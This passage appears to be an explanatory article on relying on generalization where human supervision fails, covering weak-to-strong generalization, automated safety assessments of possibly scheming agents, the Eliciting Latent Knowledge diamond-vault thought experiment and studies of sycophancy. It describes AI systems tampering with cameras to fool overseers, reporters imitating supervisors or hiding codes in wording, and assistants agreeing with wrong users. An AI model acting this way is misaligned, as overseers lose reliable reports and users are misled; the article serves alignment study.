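# Relying on generalization where human supervision is no longer reliable

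## What does it mean to rely on generalization where no one can check the answer?

In machine learning, generalization is a model's ability to handle cases that were not in its training data, as when a spam filter catches a new kind of message. Developers normally measure it by testing the model on examples that were kept out of training and have known answers. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, would rely on generalization where this measurement is impossible. Developers would train a model on questions that people can answer, or on answers that are probably wrong in places, and then use it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

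Relying on generalization becomes necessary if AI systems come to do work that people cannot judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. A human reader could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, raises the similar question of whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. Developers can mostly pay people to answer such questions now, but Leike expects that to change.

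### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reward models

A large language model starts out as a text predictor. In pretraining, a developer repeatedly adjusts it to predict each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before. No one has to mark its predictions as right or wrong, because the text already contains the answers. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (Kirgis, 2025) notes that any word can serve as data or as a label. A model that predicts well has learned a good deal about what the text describes, but it is not yet an assistant. Burns and colleagues report that the pretrained version of GPT-4 did not readily follow instructions.

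Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far fewer examples, that fits the model to a particular job. Many of these examples carry a label, which is an answer or rating from a supervisor. The supervisor may be a person or, in an experiment, a weaker model standing in for one. A label is distinct from the ground truth, which is the correct answer whether or not anyone can establish it. When a doctor misreads an X-ray, the diagnosis is the label and the patient's actual condition is the ground truth.

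Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to extend a limited supply of human judgments to new answers. Raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the reward model to predict their choices. The reward model then scores new answers while the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, in remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced, called the reward model a "vibe check" because it measures what raters tend to like, which is only a proxy for solving the problem. The proxy works well enough as long as raters can recognize a good answer.

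### A safety assessment that no one can test

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a developer that asks its AI research agent, Agent N, whether the agent's successor, Agent N+1, is safe to deploy. Agent N and its human colleagues must produce an "overall safety assessment", a calibrated estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective ("scheming"). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

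It is too dangerous to test whether a sufficiently capable agent does harm by deploying it and watching what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) calls tasks with this problem "unsafe to verify". The assessor therefore has to work from indirect evidence, such as honesty evaluations, experiments on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and readings of Agent N+1's internal activations. It must judge how much each result reveals about how an agent would behave in situations that are too dangerous to create.

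Combining the results is a separate difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But if all ten assume the same unproven theory of how such agents behave, a mistake in that theory could undermine all of them, and the true risk is much higher than if they were independent. An assessment that ignored this would be badly overconfident, even if every paper were correct within its stated uncertainty.

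Parts of this arrangement already exist. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), of the AI developer Anthropic, calls automated auditing the best available measure of how aligned a model is, though a very imperfect one. One model tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and a separate model judges the transcript. Leike also stresses that, as of January 2026, people could still read and understand what the models produced, which kept the problem in what he calls "easy mode".

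### Tasks that people judge well and tasks that they judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues, building on earlier work by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as checking whether a proof is valid, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

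Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, yet people recognize buses very well, and their labels can train a model to do the same. Bowkis and colleagues put much ordinary writing in this class too. The problem lies with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. More human feedback does not fix this, because approval on such tasks is a poor sign of correctness.

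A safety assessment involves all of these. Agent N may have to write the code that runs an honesty test, which is a crisp task. It may have to decide whether a particular reply was evasive, which is fuzzy, but a careful reader can judge it. Then it has to say what a few hundred such results imply about an agent with far more power than any test gave it, and there is little reason to trust human judgment on that question.

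Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research falls into the hard class. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes work that aims to improve a crisp metric, "normal science", and conceptual research. He is fairly optimistic about the experimental part of alignment research, because humanity has a good record of evaluating normal science. He worries about the conceptual part, where the only check is that "humans think about it", which he considers weak evaluation.

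The good record is due largely to being able to correct mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and Bowkis and colleagues note that they gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. If a safety assessment is overoptimistic, there may not be time to correct it.

Leike responds that developers need only build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they could read because alignment is their own field. But finding the flaw in an argument is harder than reading it, particularly when training has rewarded the AI for convincing its readers. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of training to concentrate the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to look. Leike also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025,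 despite working on them for a good part of the year.

### Three kinds of labels, three bets

What a developer can try on a hard-to-supervise task depends on the labels at hand.

**People may have trustworthy labels only for easier problems.** The developer in the running example may have files on older, weaker systems whose behavior people now understand well. It could train the assessor on settled questions about those systems and then ask about Agent N+1. The developer would be betting on easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model trained only on easy, reliably labeled problems performs well on harder ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) start with a pretrained model and labeled examples from a significantly easier task, then test the model on the hard task.

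Bowkis and colleagues describe a version closer to the safety assessment. A developer might train an agent to predict the outcomes of existing honesty evaluations, hoping the agent learns enough about what drives model behavior to design an experiment that exposes a dishonest model. But if the existing evaluations measure honesty badly, the agent trains on bad measurements.

An "easy" problem here should mean one whose answer is easy to check, even if the problem is difficult to solve. In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as alignment research, and that people are better at evaluating the protocols mainly because more work has gone into cryptography. On this view, a developer should train on difficult problems with reliable answers and hope that the skill transfers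 to other subjects. Ansh thinks this is probably easier than transfer from simple problems to difficult ones, but far from guaranteed.

**Labels that are informative but wrong in a pattern.** People can also label the hard task itself, imperfectly. For example, reviewers might grade past safety assessments better than chance but regularly give too much credit to a long list of studies that agree. A model trained on these grades can learn this systematic error because it is predictable, whereas random errors would follow no rule and would tend to average out over many examples.

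Weak-to-strong generalization is the bet that a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels will outperform that supervisor. The reasoning is that the strong model already has the relevant abilities, so the labels only need to show which task the supervisor means. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, describes the aim as following the supervisor's intent even on problems with flawed labels.

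Burns and colleagues test the bet with a small model in the human's place. They fine-tune the small model on ground-truth labels, have it label new examples, and fine-tune a large model on the results. For comparison they also fine-tune the large model directly on ground truth, and its score is the strong ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

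Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90. The student recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the flawed labels. Calculating PGR requires ground truth for all three scores. Nobody has that for the assessment of Agent N+1, so a developer who relies on such experiments is also assuming that the results from small models supervising large ones will hold when people are the supervisors.

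The evidence about Agent N+1 might rest on concepts that reviewers cannot follow, which would make their ratings nearly worthless as labels. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out what a pretrained model knows without any external labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) do this by searching for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. For the safety assessment, the developer might collect statements of the form "assessment A is better founded than assessment B" and look for the most coherent set of verdicts, with the rule that A and B cannot each beat the other.

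Wen and colleagues applied a variant of the method to 5,000 pairs of answers and trained a reward model for a version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, without human labels. The hope is that pretraining has already given the model a concept of truth or quality, and that selecting for coherence will recover it. But it might instead recover whichever concept the model picks out most readily. In a set of safety assessments, that could be how professional each one sounds.

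### Improving the judge instead

All three bets leave people's judgment as weak as it was. Scalable oversight instead tries to help people judge better, for instance by having AI systems debate in front of them or by splitting a task into parts they can check. Ansh describes the difference as strengthening the overseer versus trying to get good behavior out of a model whose overseer stays weak. A reviewer of the safety assessment might rule on one disputed step at a time while another AI argues the opposite case. If that worked, the reviewer's labels would become trustworthy and ordinary training would be enough.

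The two approaches combine easily. Ansh describes a scheme in which a model points out flaws in two answers, a human rater picks the better one and states how confident the choice is, and the developer trains a reward model only on the confident choices. Leike, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), also expects to use both. He writes that either would be enough if it worked perfectly, and that generalization could cover the tasks where better oversight is not available. He would rather not rely on it there, because without ground truth or any means of evaluation the developer takes a "leap of faith". A highly capable model would probably recognize when this was happening, and that would be a natural time for it to turn against its developer.

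A model doesn't have to be hostile to generalize badly from questions people can check to questions they can't. A truthful reporter gives the answer it believes is true, while a supervisor imitator gives the answer its supervisor would reach. The two can give the same answers to every question people can check, so that their differences appear only on the questions people can't.

"Truthful" here describes a model that reports what it believes. Burns and colleagues would call such a model honest, and they keep "truthful" for a model whose reports are true. A model that is truthful in our sense can be mistaken about Agent N+1, but its mistakes come from its own beliefs rather than from copying the reviewers' mistakes.

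Training on flawed labels does not clearly favor a model that reports the truth over one that imitates its supervisors. The research group EleutherAI points out that a model could fit such labels more closely by learning the supervisor's errors along with the task. Suppose two assessors trained on the same reviewers' verdicts agree about every past system that the reviewers judged correctly. Asked about Agent N+1, the truthful reporter warns that the ten reassuring papers share an assumption it believes is false. The imitator answers that the agent is safe, as the reviewers would have, and the developer has no verified answer to show which assessor is right. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed until they are catastrophic.

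## Why might a model learn to predict its supervisor instead of reporting the truth?

The distinction between a model that reports the truth and one that imitates its supervisor comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report uses a thought experiment about a stolen diamond to ask how people could get an AI system to disclose facts that it relies on but that its output does not show. It calls the truthful reporter the "direct translator" and the imitator the "human simulator".

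### The diamond and the camera

The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery that can stop even sophisticated robbers. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences, people or a model trained on their judgments rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence with the best-rated footage.

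A security system can get good footage by keeping the diamond safe, but also by letting a thief take it and leave a fake on the pedestal, or by making the camera show an old recording. People who see only the footage would approve of all three. More cameras would make people harder to fool, but people would be adding them to protect the diamond from their own security system. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on more cameras, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every one.

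The predictor may hold the missing information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief tampers with the camera, its calculation must account for the tampering. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this information latent knowledge and proposes adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer were "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

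To train the reporter, the developer needs questions with known answers. People can supply these for simple situations, such as when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The developer would train the reporter on those and then ask it about plans that nobody can follow, betting that what it learned from easy questions carries over to hard ones.

### Two ways to answer the same questions

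To work out what such a reporter might learn, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities that describe how each one depends on others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

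The truthful reporter translates what is in the predictor's net into the person's categories. It finds the points where the predictor places the diamond, works out which of those categories they fall into, and answers accordingly. The imitator uses only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor's net. It calculates what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

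If a thief replaces the diamond with an undetectable fake, the truthful reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the imitator answers that it is still there. A developer who used the imitator to choose between plans would again be rewarding the system for making the diamond look safe on camera when it isn't.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to restate the problem formally and to relate an agent's training environment to its picture of the world. They too describe giving answers that people would judge true as a natural, though undesirable, way for an agent to generalize.

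### A supervisor who errs on 60 questions in 1,000

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the vault and gets 60 of them wrong. The errors are systematic, because the supervisor answers that the diamond is safe whenever a thief has swapped it for a glass copy. Suppose also that the predictor represents the right answer in all 1,000 cases.

The truthful reporter matches 940 of the 1,000 labels, because it answers correctly on the 60 cases where the label is wrong. The imitator has learned how the supervisor reasons, including the blind spot for glass copies, so it matches all 1,000. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a score for how badly its answers fit the labels, so here training favors the imitator. If the errors were random, both reporters would match about 940 labels, and training would favor neither.

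Removing the 60 bad labels does not make training favor the truthful reporter, because both reporters answer the remaining 940 questions correctly and so have identical loss on them. Adding more trusted labels of the same kind does not help either, since a perfect imitator of the supervisor is correct wherever the supervisor is. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* draws the same conclusion: training gives the AI "no reason to prefer" one policy to the other.

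The outcome then depends on the inductive bias of training, its tendency to settle on one model rather than another when both fit the data equally well. This is why Christiano and colleagues discuss flawed labels only in an appendix. They see several promising ways to deal with errors. A developer could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that a particular alternative is better, or train an AI critic to point out where the person may be mistaken. The developer could also look for the few labels that most strongly push the reporter toward imitation and recheck them.

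They also argue that if training on perfect labels favored the truthful reporter, it would still do so with a few errors in the labels. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train the truthful reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. Experiments would have to show how many wrong labels it takes to make an actual model predict its supervisor instead. If training didn't favor the truthful reporter, a model could learn either reporter even from perfect labels.

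### Labels that the supervisor could not have given

A label can separate the two reporters only if it is right on a question that the supervisor would get wrong. One way to produce such labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case, since the operator knows what happened. A reporter that imitates the watching supervisor makes mistakes on these cases that a truthful reporter does not.

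Christiano and colleagues respond to this proposal by describing a better imitator. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the supervisor checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. An imitator that reasons with human concepts but checks all hundred flaws would catch the operator whichever of them it exploited. It would still miss a plan that exploits a physical effect unknown to people, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

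AI assistants might close this gap by teaching people more. The authors doubt that teaching could keep up, because training might build knowledge into the predictor more efficiently than people can come to understand it. In their example, a model that could explain why each protein folds as it does might be far harder to train than a successor to AlphaFold that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

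*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then considers searching directly for whatever view of the world would let people predict the footage best, and having people adopt it. But the best view might contain no variable for "diamond". People who adopted it could predict the footage but would have lost the concept they wanted to ask about. The paper calls matching a model's concepts to human ones "ontology identification" and treats it as a central part of the problem.

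### Penalties that should count against the imitator

These exchanges follow the same method as the rest of the paper. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training produces a bad reporter. The breaker does not have to show that this world is likely, only that in it the model understands the question, has the information to answer it, and gives a plainly wrong answer.

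If better data cannot break the tie, a penalty on how the reporter works might. The developer would minimize a sum:

total loss = label loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters fit the labels equally well, training favors the one with the smaller penalty. The task is to find a property to penalize that always gives the truthful reporter the smaller penalty.

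A model might learn to predict its supervisor because that can take fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, than reporting the truth. Predicting the supervisor requires a whole model of how the supervisor reasons, and the size of that model depends only on the supervisor. Reporting the truth requires only a translation of the relevant concepts from the predictor's internal state, but the translation can grow with the predictor. If the predictor reasons about atoms or physical fields, turning its state into "there are two people in the room" may take a very long calculation. Suppose modeling the supervisor takes a million parameters. A penalty on the number of parameters would then favor truth if translation takes 100,000, and imitation if it takes ten million.

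**Computation.** The imitator must work through the supervisor's reasoning for every question, whereas the truthful reporter can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. A penalty on computing time would therefore favor the truthful reporter. But in a predictor with, say, 10 trillion variables, even looking things up may be slow, and the supervisor's reasoning might be quick to reproduce on the training questions. Harder questions would slow the imitator down, but the truthful reporter couldn't answer some of them either, such as those that require reading an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones, and leave open whether choosing questions cleverly could give the truthful reporter a lasting advantage.

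The imitator has to know what people would observe, so it needs the predicted footage, which the predictor calculates last. The truthful reporter can use earlier results. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later tears. The truthful reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the imitator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the tear will show on camera. A penalty on using late results should therefore count against the imitator.

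In the counterexample, a robber first tampers perfectly with the camera, then takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can learn to stop as soon as it is certain either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. It would then answer "safe" before the theft.

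The developer can also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across similar cases. If two nearly identical plans both involve tampering, but a person could detect it in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably imitating the person.

A subtler check also uses the vault example. Suppose certain plans repeatedly access one location in the vault's computer memory, and this corrupts the camera for reasons that the predictor represents and people do not understand. Under these plans, tampering happens 49 percent of the time and the vault stops the thief 1 percent of the time, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People expect each of these events 1 percent of the time, so when the diamond looks safe, they would consider the two explanations equally likely.

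Over many such plans, the imitator reports tampering in about 25 percent of cases, a safe diamond in about 25 percent, and both in only 0.5 percent. At those rates, unrelated events would both occur in about 6 percent of cases. The truthful reporter's figures are 49 percent, 1 percent and 0.5 percent respectively, as expected for unrelated events. The imitator rarely reports both because it copies a person reasoning backward from the footage, who treats tampering and safety as rival explanations.

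An imitator could learn to adjust its answers to hide this pattern. It would first need to know where people's expectations are wrong, and running the predictor many times to find out would be slow. But a smaller model might be enough. If the person's net has size N, the predictor's could be a trillion times larger, while the imitator might find enough of the person's mistakes with a model of size 2N. Imitation would then still take less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may yet give the truthful reporter a large advantage.

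### What the prize entries added

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside proposals in early 2022 with *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Entrants had to propose an approach that worked in a world combining all the awkward features of the earlier counterexamples, or argue that some of those features were impossible or incompatible. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. A proposal could win a prize by surviving the counterexamples already listed, without solving the problem.

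Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. Two worlds could produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and taken it in the other. The imitator uses only the footage, so it gives the same answer in both worlds, while the truthful reporter gives different answers. A reward for variation should therefore favor the truthful reporter.

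A randomizing reporter defeats this idea. Like the imitator, it starts with every situation a person would consider possible given the footage. It then uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one and describes it. Its answers vary a great deal with the predictor's state, but the variation has nothing to do with whether anyone took the diamond. This reporter is hardly more complicated than the imitator, and ARC had already listed it as a counterexample, so the best of these entries received honorable mentions.

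Other entrants proposed training a second AI on the reporter's answers, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when this worked. A reporter could earn this reward by encoding information in its choice of words. Restricting it to short answers and checking them for consistency would prevent the simplest codes, but the reporter might still encode information in details that can't be determined from the footage, such as events on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to these proposals because defeating them required an extra pessimistic assumption, that the reporter can find such codes with little computation.

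Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. For example, in a series of thefts, the thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. A reporter that imitates its supervisor would report a theft nine times and then a safe diamond, while a truthful reporter's answers would barely change. But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed from the predictor's internal state alone. If the predictor stored its description of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely alter its state but would describe a very different world.

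Other proposals trained the model on judgments from increasingly good supervisors, starting with careful people and moving to people with more time and better tools, in the hope that the model would extend the series to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate a supervisor slightly better than the best one in training, who can still miss tampering. Telling the model which supervisor gave each label does not solve this, because it may learn how the labels were produced and behave unpredictably when asked for a level of supervision that never occurred in training.

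*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, aiming to draw out the model's knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator in deployment. ARC's objection applies here too, since no training label comes from an ideal evaluator.

### Does the worst case matter?

Christiano and colleagues adopt the worst-case standard because a method that works on systems of about human ability might fail soon afterward, leaving no time to develop another. They also think it speeds up research, since people can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

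A counterexample of this kind shows only that a method carries no guarantee, not how often real training would produce the imitator. Real training may favor the truth, because the predictor has already worked out what happened, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer. Much also depends on whether the model's concepts resemble human ones. If they do, the translation is short, and the argument against penalizing complexity loses its force. The paper accepts that present language models may think mostly in human concepts, but considers it equally possible that some of their reasoning is quite alien.

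*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also assumes that training has some sensible biases. For example, it sets aside reporters that answer correctly until 2022 and then answer "banana" to everything, on the grounds that ordinary training methods should rule them out. The optimist's hope that training will also rule out the imitator is weaker, because the imitator follows a simple, coherent rule that matches exactly how the labels were produced. A predictor that has learned about people will also contain a model of how they judge things, which the reporter could reuse. This makes imitation easier to learn than the simplest version of the thought experiment suggests, and it probably applies strongly to language models, which learn from human writing.

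Many machine learning researchers similarly believe that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because each later update is small. One group of prize entries built on this view by proposing to train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and to penalize differences between successive reporters. When the predictor is simple, translation may be the easiest way to answer, so the first reporter would be truthful.

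The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor can learn an entirely new way of modeling the world while its predictions change only gradually. The new model might contribute very little to each prediction at first, but a truthful reporter would still need a whole new translation for it. Imitating people for that part could be simpler, and the resulting reporter could be truthful about some subjects and imitate people on others.

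Opinions differed within the team, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. If they had to manage with a powerful AI at short notice, the team suggests training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A single truthful reporter would be enough. A reporter that has failed in the expected way will tend to repeat what people already believe, so a lone warning deserves attention. The rule would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

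This practical plan requires only that some combination of methods favors the truth once, not that training favors it in general. The thought experiment can't show whether that happens in actual models, but it does suggest measuring how hard a model's concepts are to translate compared with how hard its supervisor is to imitate.

### Answers that come out true under the wrong interpretation

The labels might also produce a reporter that neither tells the truth nor predicts the supervisor. Suppose the thief comes through the east door in every theft in the training data. A reporter could then use the predictor's variable for "someone opened the east door" to answer whether the diamond is gone, and its answers would match every label. If a thief later enters through the roof and leaves an empty pedestal in full view of the camera, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, which is false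 and which no supervisor would say.

Such interpretations are hard to exclude because whether a sentence is true depends on what its words refer to. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has at least one interpretation that makes them all true, and usually there are many. A large predictor has an enormous number of internal quantities that words could refer to, so the larger it is compared with the set of labels, the more unintended interpretations are likely to fit them.

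More varied data would expose the reporter that relies on the east door, since few things coincide exactly with the presence of a diamond. A reporter that invents a new interpretation for each question to make the expected label true would be harder to expose. Each answer would be a correct translation under its own interpretation but would reveal nothing about what the predictor represents. A penalty on complexity or computation would count against such a reporter, but it would also count against the truthful one if the true translation were long.

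*ELK Thought Dump* compares this problem with that of the "radical interpreter", a hypothetical being from philosophy who has all the information needed to work out what a language means but does not yet understand it. The developer of a reporter must work out what the predictor's variables mean with less evidence, because they cannot consult the physical facts wherever those would be useful, as the interpreter could.

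Christiano and colleagues raise a similar concern about people who try to interpret a model's internal workings directly. Where human concepts correspond to very complicated functions of the model's state, a reporter could "make up" the structure that people hope to find. Consistent answers are then weak evidence, because the reporter may have searched for an interpretation that makes its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues want to know whether the answers agree because of some structure in the predictor or because the reporter manufactured the agreement.

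The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later pursued this idea in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which illustrates a method that looks for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules, and gliders are small patterns of cells that travel across it. If sensor readings are correlated because a glider passes from one sensor to the next, the structure responsible for the correlation is a good candidate for what "glider" means inside the model. An arbitrary interpretation that only fits the labels would not explain the correlation. In 2021 ARC preferred this approach to the others it had considered, but said it could not yet define "reason" precisely.

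## Do models trained on human judgment pick up human mistakes?

In the vault thought experiment, the supervisor makes predictable mistakes that a model can learn. Real raters also make predictable mistakes, and models trained on their judgments sometimes give wrong answers that people approve. These answers alone do not show that the models imitate their supervisors, because models can produce them for other reasons.

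Suppose a model summarizes a medical trial and wrongly reports that the drug worked. It may be **copying a human belief**, because its raters thought drugs of this type work and preferred summaries that agreed. It may be **exploiting a gap in checking**, because its raters had no opinion about the drug but rarely looked at the data, so training rewarded confident summaries whether or not they were right. Or it may **lack the knowledge** to read the statistics, in which case it would have made the mistake no matter who trained it.

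Copying most closely resembles the supervisor imitator from the previous section. Experimenters can test whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge by asking the same question neutrally, or by training the model on ground truth to see whether it improves. Copying is harder to distinguish from exploiting a gap, because both produce answers that raters like. The best clue is whether people held the false belief before they saw the model's answer.

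### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks human approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test they chose 15 famous poems and confirmed that each assistant could name the poets. They then asked for an analysis of each poem while crediting it to the wrong poet. Assistants told that John Donne's "Song" was by Sylvia Plath often discussed it as hers without correcting the user.

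The assistants were repeating the belief of whoever was asking, which is what a supervisor imitator would do if it treated the user as its supervisor. They answered correctly when asked directly who wrote the poems, so the result cannot be explained by missing knowledge or by a false belief about Donne learned in training.

Other tests in the same paper are harder to interpret. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2. But a model that is unsure of its answer may reasonably treat an objection as evidence, and the authors acknowledge that how far a model should defer is a "nuanced question".

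Sharma and colleagues tested whether human ratings encourage this behavior by analyzing 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the raters had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

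The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained the user's error, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the false answer 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Many of the misconceptions were popular myths, so some workers may have already believed them while others were persuaded by good writing, and the experiment cannot separate these two causes.

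In a further test, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and let the reward model pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have picked one about 25 percent of the time, presumably because some sets of samples contained no truthful answer. The reward model's preferences account for the other 50 percentage points.

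Human ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin by testing 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five families of open models. The checkpoints ranged from the pretrained base model, through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, to the released model.

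The base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every later checkpoint had this habit. Some kind of fine-tuning therefore seems to introduce it, though not necessarily the stage that uses preference ratings. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the fine-tuned models gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of. This is evidence against missing knowledge as the cause, since that would make a model give way more often when it was less sure.

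A model's text may not reveal why it agreed. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed types of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the type 57.8 percent of the time, whereas the model's internal representations separated the three types perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. This suggests that similar answers can come from different processes. But the types also responded most strongly to different inputs, so some of the separation may reflect differences between the situations.

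In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) review the literature and find five main ways of measuring sycophancy, but no evaluation of whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. They also find it difficult to distinguish sycophancy from related concepts. A high sycophancy score alone therefore does not show that a model learned to please its raters.

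### Could bad labels make a model worse than before?

Suppose a pretrained model answers 90 percent of a set of questions correctly, while the people who label them get 80 percent right and their errors follow a pattern. If the model then learned to match their labels perfectly, its accuracy would fall to 80 percent. That would be strong evidence that it had copied their mistakes, since it was more accurate before it was trained on the labels.

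Canavan and colleagues write that fine-tuning on erroneous human supervision can leave a model worse than its base version, and cite Wang, Yue and Chen's *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025). The main experiments in that paper compare models trained to imitate correct solutions with models trained to criticize flawed ones, using critiques written by GPT-4o. The models trained on critiques scored 4 to 10 percent higher on six mathematics benchmarks. That is a reason to doubt that imitation makes the best use of training data, but the experiments do not test what happens when the human labels are wrong, so Canavan and colleagues' claim needs more direct support.

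### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

Sycophancy research mostly measures whether a model agrees with someone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether training a model with RLHF made people worse at recognizing its wrong answers, using two tasks for which the researchers could establish the correct answers. Wen later led the work on unsupervised elicitation.

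In the first task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people without time limits had already determined the correct answers. The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.

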